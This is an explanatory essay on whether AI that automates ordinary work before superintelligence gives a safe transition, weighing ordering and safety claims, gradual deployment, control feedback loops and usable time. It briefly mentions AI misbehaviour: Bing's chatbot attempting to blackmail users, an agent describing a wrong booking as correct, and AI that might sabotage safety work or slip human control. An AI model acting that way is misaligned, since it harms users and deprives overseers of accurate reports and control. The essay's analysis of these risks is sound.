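# Is AI that automates jobs before it becomes superintelligent a safe transitional stage?

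## What does it mean for automation to come before superintelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some work that people used to be paid for, and many researchers, company heads and politicians expect it to do much more. They also expect, or at least take seriously, superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything that requires thought. Some of them think AI will take over much ordinary work years before it becomes superintelligent, and that those years, if governments and companies manage them well, would leave the world better prepared. Others reply that dangerous capabilities may arrive at the same time as job losses or before them, and that mass automation has dangers of its own.

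### Terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research, strategy and persuasion. A chess program on a phone is already far better than the best human players, but only at chess. A superintelligent system would also be far better than the best chemists, generals and campaign managers at their work.

Published definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how capable a system must be. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought to the US Congress in September 2026 would ban AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or that could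 destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold, requiring only that the system "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks. Under that wording, a good enough AI office assistant might count as superintelligent, and it would make little sense to ask whether automation comes first.

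The US government now uses "superintelligence" more broadly. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the old one's legal definition, which is broad enough to cover a spam filter. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that both terms appear side by side on department websites. A federal document from late 2026 that mentions Super Intelligence is probably about AI in general.

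The *automation stage* is a period in which AI does a large share of paid work but is not yet superintelligent. For example, an insurance firm could use AI that is not superintelligent to read claims, check them against policies, write letters and settle nine cases in ten, while a smaller staff handles disputes and inspects roofs in person.

*Displacement* is the loss of a job or of pay because AI does the work, whether or not the person finds other work. A translator who keeps every client but now corrects machine drafts at half the old rate has been displaced without ever being unemployed. The definition includes loss of pay because wages can collapse even when people keep their jobs. The essay *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* argues that permanent unemployment gets far too much attention, but it concedes that few people would want full employment at extremely low wages.

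Official statistics define displacement more narrowly, and they count job losses whether or not AI caused them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counted 3.3 million Americans who, between 2023 and 2025, lost jobs they had held for at least three years because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their position was abolished. By January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again, while 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had left the labour force, according to the bureau's companion note, *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). That leaves somewhat under a fifth still looking for work.

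*Durable unemployment* is a lasting state in which people have no skill that employers would pay for, as opposed to time spent between jobs. In *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*, Holden Karnofsky takes the usual example of truck drivers. He argues that self-driving trucks would not add over 3 million Americans to the unemployed, because the drivers would get other jobs, as people did through centuries of earlier automation. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task with economic value, including caring for people who want a human carer and fiddly physical work that is easy for human hands but too hard for robots. Durable unemployment therefore requires much more capable AI than displacement does, and an automation stage could be well advanced with hardly any of it.

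*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from the laboratory into everyday use by firms and people. Smartphones, navigation apps and automatic translation all went from a tiny niche to very wide use in under a decade. These examples come from the notes to the newsletter edition of *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, an essay by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. Diffusion is even faster when a technology arrives through a system people already use, as spam filters did through email.

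AI can't automate a large share of paid work until many firms buy it, trust it and reorganise around it. A superintelligent system, by contrast, could exist in one company's data centre before anyone outside the company had used it.

### Two separate claims

Anyone who calls the automation stage a safe transition is making two claims. The *ordering claim* is that broad automation comes long enough before superintelligence for people to learn something and act on it. Three months would be too short. The *safety claim* is that the interval leaves people better able to handle what follows.

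AI could automate jobs before it becomes superintelligent without that stage being safe. Automation might spread through offices and factories for fifteen years while the countries affected grow angrier, worse at governing themselves and more suspicious of one another. Or those years might be calm but teach people the wrong lessons. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a forum essay, gives the usual argument for gradual progress, that people can experiment with weaker systems before any system can cause a catastrophe. Its author's confidence in that argument depends on how closely the dangers of a superhuman AI resemble those of an AI only twice as capable as a human. If the dangers are very different, long experience with AI that does office work would do little to prepare people for superintelligence.

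The reverse combination is just as coherent. Someone can believe that a decade of ordinary automation would do the world a great deal of good, but that no such decade is coming. Forethought's view of a sudden leap to superintelligence follows this pattern. It thinks such a leap would be unusually dangerous, partly because the world would lack help that earlier changes could have supplied, such as infrastructure for coordination or reliable ways to automate safety work. This is why it is interested in deliberately changing the order in which these developments arrive.

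The claims also need different evidence, because the ordering claim is a forecast about technology and markets, while the safety claim is mostly about institutions and whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Even if the safety claim is true, the transitional stage may not be safe, because people could be better prepared than they would otherwise have been and still not be prepared enough.

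### Possible orders

The same essay, which Forethought posted on its own website as *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), describes three illustrative paths. Two terms help explain them. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI building better AI, which in turn builds even better AI, and an *intelligence explosion* is the rapid, accelerating rise in capability that this process might cause.

On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI systems carry out increasingly ambitious tasks and growth picks up in many industries. People learn by trial and error how to live with autonomous, roughly human-level AI agents. Some owners become enormously rich while large numbers of workers lose their jobs. Research speeds up in all fields but still needs humans, and an intelligence explosion begins only later. By the time superintelligence arrives, AI has become a much bigger political issue, governments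 may be struggling to keep up with industry, and quite different groups may be in power.

Forethought describes both a good and a bad version of this transition. In the good version, society becomes richer, less corrupt, more aware of AI and more willing to pay for safety. In the bad version, a growing class of people is unemployed, small elites make key decisions out of public view, and powerful new technologies may set off wars. Automation comes before superintelligence in both versions, which is a good reason not to infer safety from the order.

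The "silent intelligence explosion" path has almost no automation stage. AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough triggers a rapid intelligence explosion. Parliaments, courts and armies that are much as they are now then suddenly face extremely advanced AI agents, possibly rogue ones. Any mass job displacement comes afterwards, when it may be the smaller problem. Forethought thinks planning for this path is not clearly wrong, but it finds the case for concentrating on it weak, because technology seldom advances in large jumps and existing AI systems already seem close to ones that could have substantial effects.

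On the "epistemics first" path ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge), AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works more as background infrastructure than as a tool people pick up for a particular purpose. One of Forethought's examples is automated forecasting that journalists consult for their articles, much as satellite data feeds into public weather forecasts. If this goes well, those who use the right systems understand their strategic situation better than anyone can today, and large-scale deliberation or coordination may become feasible. If it goes badly, the systems people rely on to understand the world mislead or manipulate them. This path matters for the safety claim because the preparation for superintelligence doesn't come from automating jobs. A society could get wiser before superintelligence while most of its workforce is still in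 place, and mass automation might not make it any wiser.

Forethought leans towards expecting epistemic changes like these before anything like agentic superintelligence, though it is more confident that the order matters than that its prediction of the order is correct.

A fourth possibility is that job displacement and AI capability rise together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in spring 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts that forecast with the views of labour market researchers, who mostly don't expect losses on such a scale. Even if Amodei is right about the jobs, whether an automation stage follows depends on what else those systems can do. If the models that replace junior staff at law firms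 and banks also do much of the work of designing their own successors, the job losses would come when he predicts, but without the extra time to prepare for superintelligence.

Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion by starting from unemployment. To make low-skilled workers permanently unemployable, an AI would have to do everything that, say, a tenth of humans can do, which could require human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social skills. Karnofsky doubts that such an AI would be decades away from doing what successful scientists and engineers do. He sees a solid chance that AI scientists come first, since they might not need to match humans at certain physical and social skills. This doesn't contradict Amodei, because AI could displace workers on a huge scale without making anyone unemployable. But it does weaken the case for treating unemployment as a near-term problem and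 superintelligence as a distant one.

### Why no single date marks the change

All four orders are easier to describe than to date, because AI abilities are uneven. A system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that people find easier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that AI might automate significant parts of the economy before it can fold clothes, or master calculus before it learns to drive. It concludes that there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, and that policymakers should instead watch for specific dangerous capabilities, such as fully autonomous AI research.

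Hendrycks and colleagues make the same distinction by naming each threshold separately. "Recursive AI" can conduct the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. Their list has separate entries for superintelligence and for AI that can run sophisticated cyber campaigns against power grids or banks. Several of these could arrive before or after AGI. For example, a system that outthinks every living scientist would be superintelligent, but without cheap robots to direct, it would not replace plumbers.

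Forecasts can also be hard to compare because they define advanced AI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects definitions from the literature, including AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, AI that matches a well-educated adult, and AI that automates all or nearly all of its own research and development. Two forecasters who expect the same future could give different years for "advanced AI" and believe they disagree.

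Neither superintelligence nor the automation of jobs has a clear starting point. *Intermediate Superintelligence* draws attention to the period when AI is only just beginning to outperform people at open-ended tasks, which discussion tends to skip in favour of systems that are to humans as humans are to mice. Automation is also gradual, because a job is a bundle of tasks and AI takes over some of them years before others, and "a large share of paid work" has no natural cut-off. Forethought's paths depend on an order of events, but it says in a note that the changes will often build continuously and in parallel, and that it treats them as thresholds because this is useful for thinking.

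The ordering claim is therefore easier to assess as a question about overlap. By the time AI can do most AI research or cause catastrophic damage, how much ordinary work will it have taken over, and how long will people have lived with that?

### What "safe" could mean

In the narrowest sense, a stage is safe if it ends without human extinction or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that matter. The worry is *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Giella quotes a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement. The automation stage matters to this worry because of what happens during it and the state in which it leaves the people who have to deal with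 stronger systems.

A stage could pass that test and still end in a lasting concentration of power. In that case the AI does exactly what its owners want, and the problem is who owns it. Forethought's list of possible early changes includes much more centralised control of militaries and shifts in power between companies and states. Companies and governments gain and lose advantages all the time, but the danger is an advantage so large that voters, courts and rivals can never take it away.

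The remaining sense concerns severe and avoidable hardship. *The Economics of Transformative AI* observes that work is the main source of income for most people and the main use of their time in their working years. AI that replaces work therefore threatens both. Only avoidable hardship counts, because every large technical change has caused some hardship, and a standard that no period in history could meet is useless for judging this one. A clerk who loses a job, draws a decent benefit for six months and then finds another has not suffered severe hardship. A clerk who also loses their house has, and if the country's output is rising fast, the government could have prevented it.

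The same stage can meet one of these standards and fail another. A dictatorship that pays every citizen a comfortable income from its automated factories does well on hardship but fails on power. A democracy might mismanage unemployment insurance for a decade while keeping its elections honest and its AI systems under firm control. This would cause real harm, but later governments could repair much of it, whereas extinction would be permanent.

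## Why might the stage be safe, and what must be true for that?

The optimistic case for the automation stage is that people can still correct their mistakes during it. If AI does ordinary work for some years before it becomes superintelligent, people can find out how it goes wrong while they can still switch it off. They can also use those years, and the money and tools that AI brings, to prepare for systems that may be much harder to stop.

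### Gradual deployment

Drexler (2019) set out an early and detailed version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected a growing collection of AI services, while many researchers at the time pictured superintelligence as a single agent that improves itself until it has enormous power over everyone else. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design, and some would develop new services. A translation service might draw on extensive knowledge of chemistry and history, but only to translate texts. People would therefore gain experience with very capable AI before anyone built a superintelligent agent that pursued its own goals.

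Drexler's interval differs somewhat from the automation stage because some of his services could be far better than any human at their own tasks. He also revised part of his forecast four years later, after the arrival of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he still thought the services picture fitted how people were using AI, but he conceded that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had thought and that developers would probably build them. That weakens one reason for expecting a long interval, since nobody has to assemble hundreds of narrow services first.

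In 2023, OpenAI declared a policy of gradual deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It said it would release successively more powerful systems and learn from each, so that the world would not have only "one shot to get it right". It argued that a gradual transition would give people time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. But OpenAI also expected the final part of the transition to go quickly even if it started slowly, and it thought developers would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

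Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, argues that this reasoning supports a much slower schedule than OpenAI's. A developer following it would release one system, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander also considered the possibility that OpenAI was just a normal company releasing products for commercial reasons. His argument shows that releasing systems in steps is of little use without enough time between them, though it doesn't refute the case for gradual deployment.

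### Learning from mistakes

In Forethought's "turbocharged economy" path, a fairly full picture of how the stage might go, AI agents speed up growth in many industries before any intelligence explosion. Forethought doesn't expect this path to go well by itself. It suggests building technical and legal frameworks for agents of roughly human ability, keeping power balanced among people, and helping liberal governments stay relevant and legitimate. Several mechanisms could then leave the world better prepared, the most basic of which is trial and error.

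Trial and error requires many agents doing real work, people who notice and report what goes wrong, and developers who can change the system in response. It produces knowledge that laboratory tests often miss. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' account of the essay *AI as Normal Technology* by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, repeats their example of a tool for predicting sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A hospital can stop using the tool once it discovers this serious failure, and other hospitals can learn from the episode before buying anything similar.

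Software can also learn from errors faster than a human workforce can. In Drexler's example of self-driving cars, pooling the experience of N cars cuts the time needed to collect a given amount of experience to 1/N, so a thousand cars gather a year's worth in under nine hours. If the developer promptly corrects the cause of each new error, any particular car has at most a 1/N chance of being the one that makes that error. Human trainees, by contrast, each have to make many of the same beginner's mistakes.

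Drexler adds that large failures rarely come before smaller ones. Small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did, and engineers ran low-power nuclear chain reactions before anyone set off a nuclear explosion. He expects AI developers to see many surprising abilities and failures in weaker systems before they build very powerful ones. But he notes that if the world already has enough computing hardware for broadly superhuman AI when the right software arrives, the change could be faster than any in the history of technology.

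The 1/N calculation depends on errors appearing one at a time and on somebody being able to recognise and undo them. Copies of the same model share the same flaws, so an unusual event could make thousands of agents fail in the same hour. Other errors might stay hidden for years. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the published version of Narayanan's conference talk, breaks an agent's reliability into several parts, including whether people can recover from its failures. An agent that deletes a company's live database may do much more harm than one that writes a clumsy email.

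Narayanan's team measured models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most accuracy tests do not distinguish an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks from one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. A firm can safely give the first agent the tasks it is good at, but has to check everything the second one does. If ability keeps rising faster than reliability, firms will be tempted to give agents important work before they are dependable. People could then learn from many mistakes, but more of those mistakes would be serious.

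### Greater wealth

Automation that makes work cheaper makes a country richer, so the country can spend more on safety research, secure computer systems and support for displaced workers without cutting anything else. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "backdrop capacity" to mean a civilisation's general condition, including its abundance, health, wisdom and the quality of its institutions. He thinks AI could improve this condition in a huge number of ways if it has time to affect the economy before superintelligence arrives. He also warns that AI could make it worse, especially if the transition is fast and disruptive.

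Governments could have much more money to spend on safety during this stage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes deliberately slowing AI development. Even then, national output might double every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At that rate, a government could raise its safety budget a thousandfold in ten years while spending the same share of national income on it.

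A larger budget for safety research would not necessarily be enough. If the economy doubles while safety research and AI development each keep the same share of it, both budgets double, and safety research is no closer to catching up with the systems it is meant to make safe. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase. Growth alone doesn't raise that ratio. A government or company has to decide to spend proportionally more on safety, and keep doing so while its competitors spend their gains on something else.

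Wealth from automation could even shorten the stage. When an insurance firm pays for AI that handles claims, some of the money helps the developer train a more capable model. If most of the remaining gains go to a few owners who pay little tax, the government may have hardly any more to spend on preparation, even though the country is richer.

### Familiarity with AI

Everyday use of AI could improve the judgement of voters and officials, and it might also make them more willing to act. A minister who has used an AI agent for two years, and has seen it book the wrong flight and then describe the booking as correct, probably understands such systems better than one who has only read a briefing. This is why OpenAI hoped that people would experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI for themselves and work out what they want from it while the stakes are fairly low.

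Alexander describes a more dramatic version of this mechanism, which he calls the fire alarm argument. In this scenario, an AI system does something frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone. The public and governments then take the danger seriously, more of the world's best scientists work on it, and rival companies may find it easier to agree on a truce. These responses would be far more useful five years before a dangerous superintelligence than five months before it.

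But a warning only helps if people respond to it. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to blackmail users in early 2023. Nobody was harmed, and people laughed it off. Alexander doubts that governments would respond responsibly to a real AI crisis, since they might ignore it or make it worse.

After years of good service from AI on tax returns and medical appointments, people may also wrongly assume that a much more capable system will be just as harmless. Or they may worry a great deal about AI, but mostly about jobs. Forethought finds it unclear which AI issues would get the most attention by the end of a turbocharged economy. A parliament that spent five years debating call-centre automation would learn something about AI, but perhaps very little about keeping control of a superintelligent system.

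### Laws and technical standards

Many small disputes over AI agents' mistakes could produce a body of law, technical standards and people who know how to enforce them. For example, if a school's AI purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100, a court has to decide whether the school, the furniture company or the developer pays. Insurers may then refuse to cover agents that have no spending limit or keep no record of their decisions, and a standards body may specify what a good record contains. Some of this, such as the record-keeping, would still be useful for supervising stronger systems.

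Governments would also need rules for the developers. OpenAI's 2023 document suggested independent audits before new systems are released, limits on how fast the most advanced projects increase their compute, and public standards for when to stop training a model or withdraw it from use. It also recommended that major governments have insight into the largest training runs. Regulators can practise most of this on systems that are not yet very dangerous, and inspectors who have audited many ordinary models are more likely to notice something odd in a later one.

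Market pressure could help too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to want close control over AI because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be commercially worthwhile. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing them. Second Thoughts observes that this outcome depends partly on a choice, since firms will be tempted to remove people from the process as AI improves. The business incentive to keep control is strongest where customers notice the errors, and weaker where the damage falls on strangers or is so unlikely that no firm expects to cause it.

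The main obstacle is that institutions are slow. Factory owners first tried to replace steam engines directly with electric power, which didn't work well. It took 40 years to learn to reorganise factories around electricity, and this required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers. In his talk, Narayanan predicts that the corresponding changes for AI will also take decades, and says they have not really started even in software engineering, an early adopter of AI. Governments can write a single safety rule much faster than that, but if they need decades of practice, a stage of five or ten years will be too short.

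Rules that work for weaker systems may also fail for more capable ones. For example, a spending limit restrains a purchasing agent much less if the agent can find a flaw in the accounting software or persuade a manager to raise the limit.

### AI tools for preparation

AI might help institutions act faster. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up the development of several kinds of AI tools, including ones that help people anticipate and understand problems and ones that help groups work together. A good AI assistant might prevent a catastrophic decision by helping officials understand a fast-changing situation. Automated negotiation might help AI companies or countries find agreements that their human negotiators would miss or reach too late.

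Forecasting is a good test of how much such tools could offer. *The near term potential of AI forecasting for public* proposes that many AI forecasters work together on a shared body of well-checked knowledge that anyone can use, and reports "signs of life" in an experiment with current systems. Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because the outcomes depend too much on chance. Even if they are right, cheap forecasts could be valuable. A small country's health ministry cannot hire a team of expert forecasters for every decision, but it could consult an AI that forecasts about as well as such a team.

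AI could also help make AI safer. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps develop more capable AI, which is better at helping. In the other, people safely use AI to find ways to control more capable AI, which they can then safely use for further research. The aim is for the safety loop to stay ahead of the capability loop, or for people to hold the capability loop back whenever safety falls behind. OpenAI's 2023 plan followed the same logic. AI would first help people evaluate the work of complex models, and later come up with new safety techniques.

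Drexler would also use AI to strengthen the world's defences. AI systems would design attacks and defences and test them against each other in simulations, and governments would install the successful defences before anyone built a dangerous agent. Such an agent would then face defenders with comparable abilities. Parts of this are plausible, since engineers already build some operating systems with mathematical proofs of their security. Carlsmith suggests that AI could extend such proofs to much more software. He also thinks that ordinary AI systems competing in the economy would make it harder for a rogue system to gain money and influence, though he doubts that this is the best place to concentrate safety efforts.

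For this to work, AI must be able to improve safety radically but unable, given people's precautions, to disempower humanity. Carlsmith calls this range of ability the "sweet spot", and he isn't sure the world will be able to benefit from it. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough. It might pass through the range so quickly that nobody has time to use it. Or people might fail to get good safety work out of systems capable of it, for instance because they don't detect errors, or even deliberate sabotage, in work that looks sound. The sweet spot may also differ between tasks. For example, AI might be good enough to help with negotiations well before it can do safety research.

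The tools also have to arrive early. Forethought's own proposal in *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* is that the right tools could help "if they're available in time". A forecasting system that becomes reliable a month before superintelligence would do little to improve laws that take two years to write.

### The conditions

These mechanisms support the conclusion that the automation stage would be a safe transition if five premises are true:

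1. The stage lasts long enough for people to learn from it and act on what they learn.
2. AI systems in the stage cannot cause an irreversible catastrophe.
3. Displaced people keep an income and political power.
4. Governments, companies and researchers use the time to prepare.
5. People can delay the next stage or refuse to enter it.

Premise 1 depends partly on whether AI has to learn in the real world. Self-driving cars have taken about two decades to develop because engineers have to test each version on real roads. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. If most AI progress resembles that of self-driving cars, slow diffusion also delays superintelligence, and the stage could last for decades. If it resembles AlphaZero's, slow diffusion makes the stage shorter, because superintelligence could arrive before most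 firms have adopted AI.

Premise 2 is necessary because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone or permanently removes human control. A stage with fraud, accidents and even some deaths could still satisfy it, provided that people remain able to respond. The premise covers people who misuse AI as well as AI that misbehaves, so an obedient system would violate it if it helped someone start a pandemic that ended civilisation. Drexler warns that advanced AI services could empower people who want to do harm and make it easier to build dangerous agents.

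Premise 2 is also in tension with the hope that AI will do much of the preparation. A system that is better at finding and repairing weaknesses in computer networks may also be better at attacking those networks. Better precautions ease the tension, because a system in a secure environment can be more capable without having a realistic way to cause a catastrophe. They do not remove it, and Carlsmith calls the sweet spot a much scarier place to spend time than earlier periods.

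Premise 3 has two parts, because an income does not guarantee political power. Workers have influence because they can strike and because governments need their taxes. People who live on an allowance from the owners of automated firms may have neither source of influence, and the owners or the government could later reduce the allowance. This would already be a failure by the standards of hardship and concentrated power. It would also make the other premises less likely to hold, since the people who profit most from rapid AI progress would decide whether to slow it down.

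Premise 4 is separate from premise 1 because time helps only if people use it. Governments could hold conferences for six years and still have no inspectors, no tested way to shut down a large AI system and no plan for lost wages. Carlsmith worries that the idea of handing safety work to AI could make people complacent about the work they must still do themselves. It could also give companies an excuse to continue dangerous development.

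Without premise 5, superintelligence would arrive when the technology was ready, whether or not people were prepared. OpenAI accepts at least part of this. Its *AI progress and recommendations* says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to robustly align and control them, and it treats a slowdown of the whole field as a decision that safety research could inform. The company's *Built for broad benefit* supports an organisation that would enable the world to slow frontier development when necessary. The document also says that AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If that forecast is right, the means of slowing down would have to exist very soon.

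Carlsmith sees arguments for and against waiting until late in the stage to restrain AI development. If people can tolerate only a limited delay, it is better to use it when AI is capable enough to help with safety. But earlier attempts at restraint could make later ones easier, because countries and companies would have practised coordinating and built some of the necessary infrastructure. He thinks it is right to be sceptical of anyone who races ahead and promises to stop at the last moment.

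The most detailed proposal for satisfying premise 5 comes from Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. In their scenario, which *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares the plan to an arms control deal, since each country could take the time it needs without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of a single year, and that it knows how hard the politics would be. The plan relies on governments, rather than technology and markets, to create most of the interval.

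All five premises have to hold, so the argument is weaker than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. But the premises are not independent. A government that can slow AI down is also better able to make the stage long enough, and one that answers to displaced workers has more reason to protect their incomes. These links could raise the combined chance above 33%, but they also mean that a single failure could make several premises false.

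### Usable time

A calculation connects Premises 1 and 4. If the automation stage lasts L years and institutions need R years before their response takes effect, the *usable time* is L − R years.

Suppose, for illustration, that the stage would last six years and that governments need two years to pass a law, hire inspectors and begin enforcing it. That leaves four years in which the law is working and people can improve it. If AI progress doubled in speed, the stage would last only three years. Governments would still need two of them, so halving the stage would cut the time with a working law by three quarters, from four years to one.

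| Speed of AI progress | Length of stage | Response time | Usable time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 6 years | 2 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Twice as fast | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Three times as fast | 2 years | 2 years | None |

When progress speeds up, usable time shrinks by a larger proportion than the stage does, because the response time stays the same. If progress is s times as fast, usable time is L/s − R, which reaches zero when s equals L/R. In this example, that is three times the original speed. At any higher speed, the law takes effect only after the stage has ended.

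The same arithmetic makes small improvements more valuable when time is short. In the three-year stage, delaying superintelligence by a year would double the usable time from one year to two, and so would cutting the response time from two years to one. This is the strongest reason to want AI tools that speed up government as well as research. If institutions sped up as much as AI progress did, halving the stage would only halve the usable time.

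Real institutions take different amounts of time to make different changes. A government might forbid one dangerous practice within months, while a new system of training and employment could take decades, so a stage long enough for the ban could be far too short for the new system. The years before a response takes effect still have some value, because people are learning during them. But the example assumes that governments start work on the first day. If they take a year to agree that the stage has begun, which is quite possible when no clear event marks its start, the three-year stage leaves no usable time.

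It also matters when progress speeds up. Alexander reports that critics of OpenAI accused it of "burning timeline", meaning that even harmless chatbots sped up AI research and left less time to prepare for dangerous systems. He then reconstructs arguments that moving faster early could provide more time later, when it is more useful. One is that if researchers find the most efficient methods now, further progress will require larger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. If they don't, an AI slightly smarter than people might discover those methods itself and improve very quickly without anyone noticing. Another is that a careful company with a two-year lead over its competitors could spend that time studying advanced systems just before they become dangerous, when research on them would be most informative.

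Alexander accepts that these arguments could work in principle, but only if moving fast early gains time later, if that later time is much more valuable, and if everyone involved then behaves responsibly. He doubts all three. OpenAI seemed to be building a lead with its language models, but Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones within months.

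## Would ordinary jobs be automated before AI research?

The automation stage would last long enough to be useful only if AI takes over a good deal of ordinary work well before it becomes superintelligent. Superintelligence would most likely come early because of *AI research automation*, the use of AI to design, train and test new AI. The stage could be long if AI can run warehouses and insurance offices ten years before it can do research on itself, but it may be very short, or not happen at all, if AI masters its own research first. People who disagree about this order often have different kinds of research and job loss in mind.

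### The economic case for jobs first

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI would transform ordinary work before it took over research and development (R&D). In their Epoch AI essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they disagreed with the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expected AI to benefit the world largely by speeding up science.

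The essay first argues that research contributes little to growth. Between 1988 and 2022, American labour productivity, the output from an hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year. In official statistics, research by private firms accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett add roughly the same amount for public research, which has a much smaller budget but spreads its benefits more widely. Private and public research together then account for about a fifth of productivity growth. Around half came from giving workers more machinery and other capital, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

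The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a company selling AI workers has a far bigger market outside research than in it. Firms also capture only part of the value of their discoveries, which gives them less reason to buy AI researchers.

The statistics may understate how much research contributes to growth. But Erdil and Barnett calculate that even if research drives all the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain, as some economists assume, 1% more research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, compared with about 0.6% for 1% more labour.

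They also argue that research jobs are hard to automate. They took 14 tasks of a medical scientist from O*NET, an American survey of occupations, and judged whether an AI could do each one by abstract reasoning alone, using only language, logic, mathematics or code. They judged that it could do six, including writing articles, applying for grants and advising doctors. The other eight included preparing tissue samples, operating electron microscopes and handling toxic materials safely. Of the five most important tasks, they judged that an AI could do only one this way. They then used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, to classify the tasks in 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work required a person to be physically present or to use a computer in complex ways.

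An AI that could do all of this could also do most routine jobs. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to take over a large share of conventional work first, in waves over several years or even decades. They expect explosive economic, medical or technological progress only afterwards, once automation has displaced people on a large scale and profoundly changed public opinion about AI. The optimistic case depends on something close to this sequence, in which voters and governments live with powerful AI for years before facing anything stronger.

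The task labels are the authors' guesses, and some are debatable. They labeled planning and directing studies of disease as requiring more than reasoning, but an AI could write the plan and leave a technician to carry it out. A laboratory could also speed up without automating everything, because scientists would have more time for work at the microscope if AI wrote their articles and grant applications.

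Erdil and Barnett point out that researchers have long had tools that automate part of their work, from ready-made software to labour-saving laboratory equipment, and that scientific progress did not explode. This is reasonable evidence about partial automation, because the tasks people still do limit the overall pace of research. It is much weaker evidence about a field in which AI could eventually do every task.

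### The truck drivers

Karnofsky's argument that AI scientists could come before lasting unemployment depends on people who lose their jobs finding new ones. Besides caring and intricate manual work, he imagines replaced truck drivers producing training data for tasks that AI does poorly, interviewing their neighbours to collect information that is hard to get otherwise, or working on small, picturesque farms. These jobs might even pay well, because automation elsewhere would leave people with more money to spend.

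Karnofsky thinks an AI that could also take every one of these jobs would probably not be decades away from doing a scientist's. He suspects that people who expect a long gap imagine that the same things are easy and difficult for AI as for humans.

Good evidence supports that suspicion. In May 2025, *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) described a video of cutting-edge robots struggling to open a refrigerator door and stock the shelves. The following year, AI did something much harder for a person than stocking a refrigerator. It solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize for each, in 88 hours, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls in a passage quoted by *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

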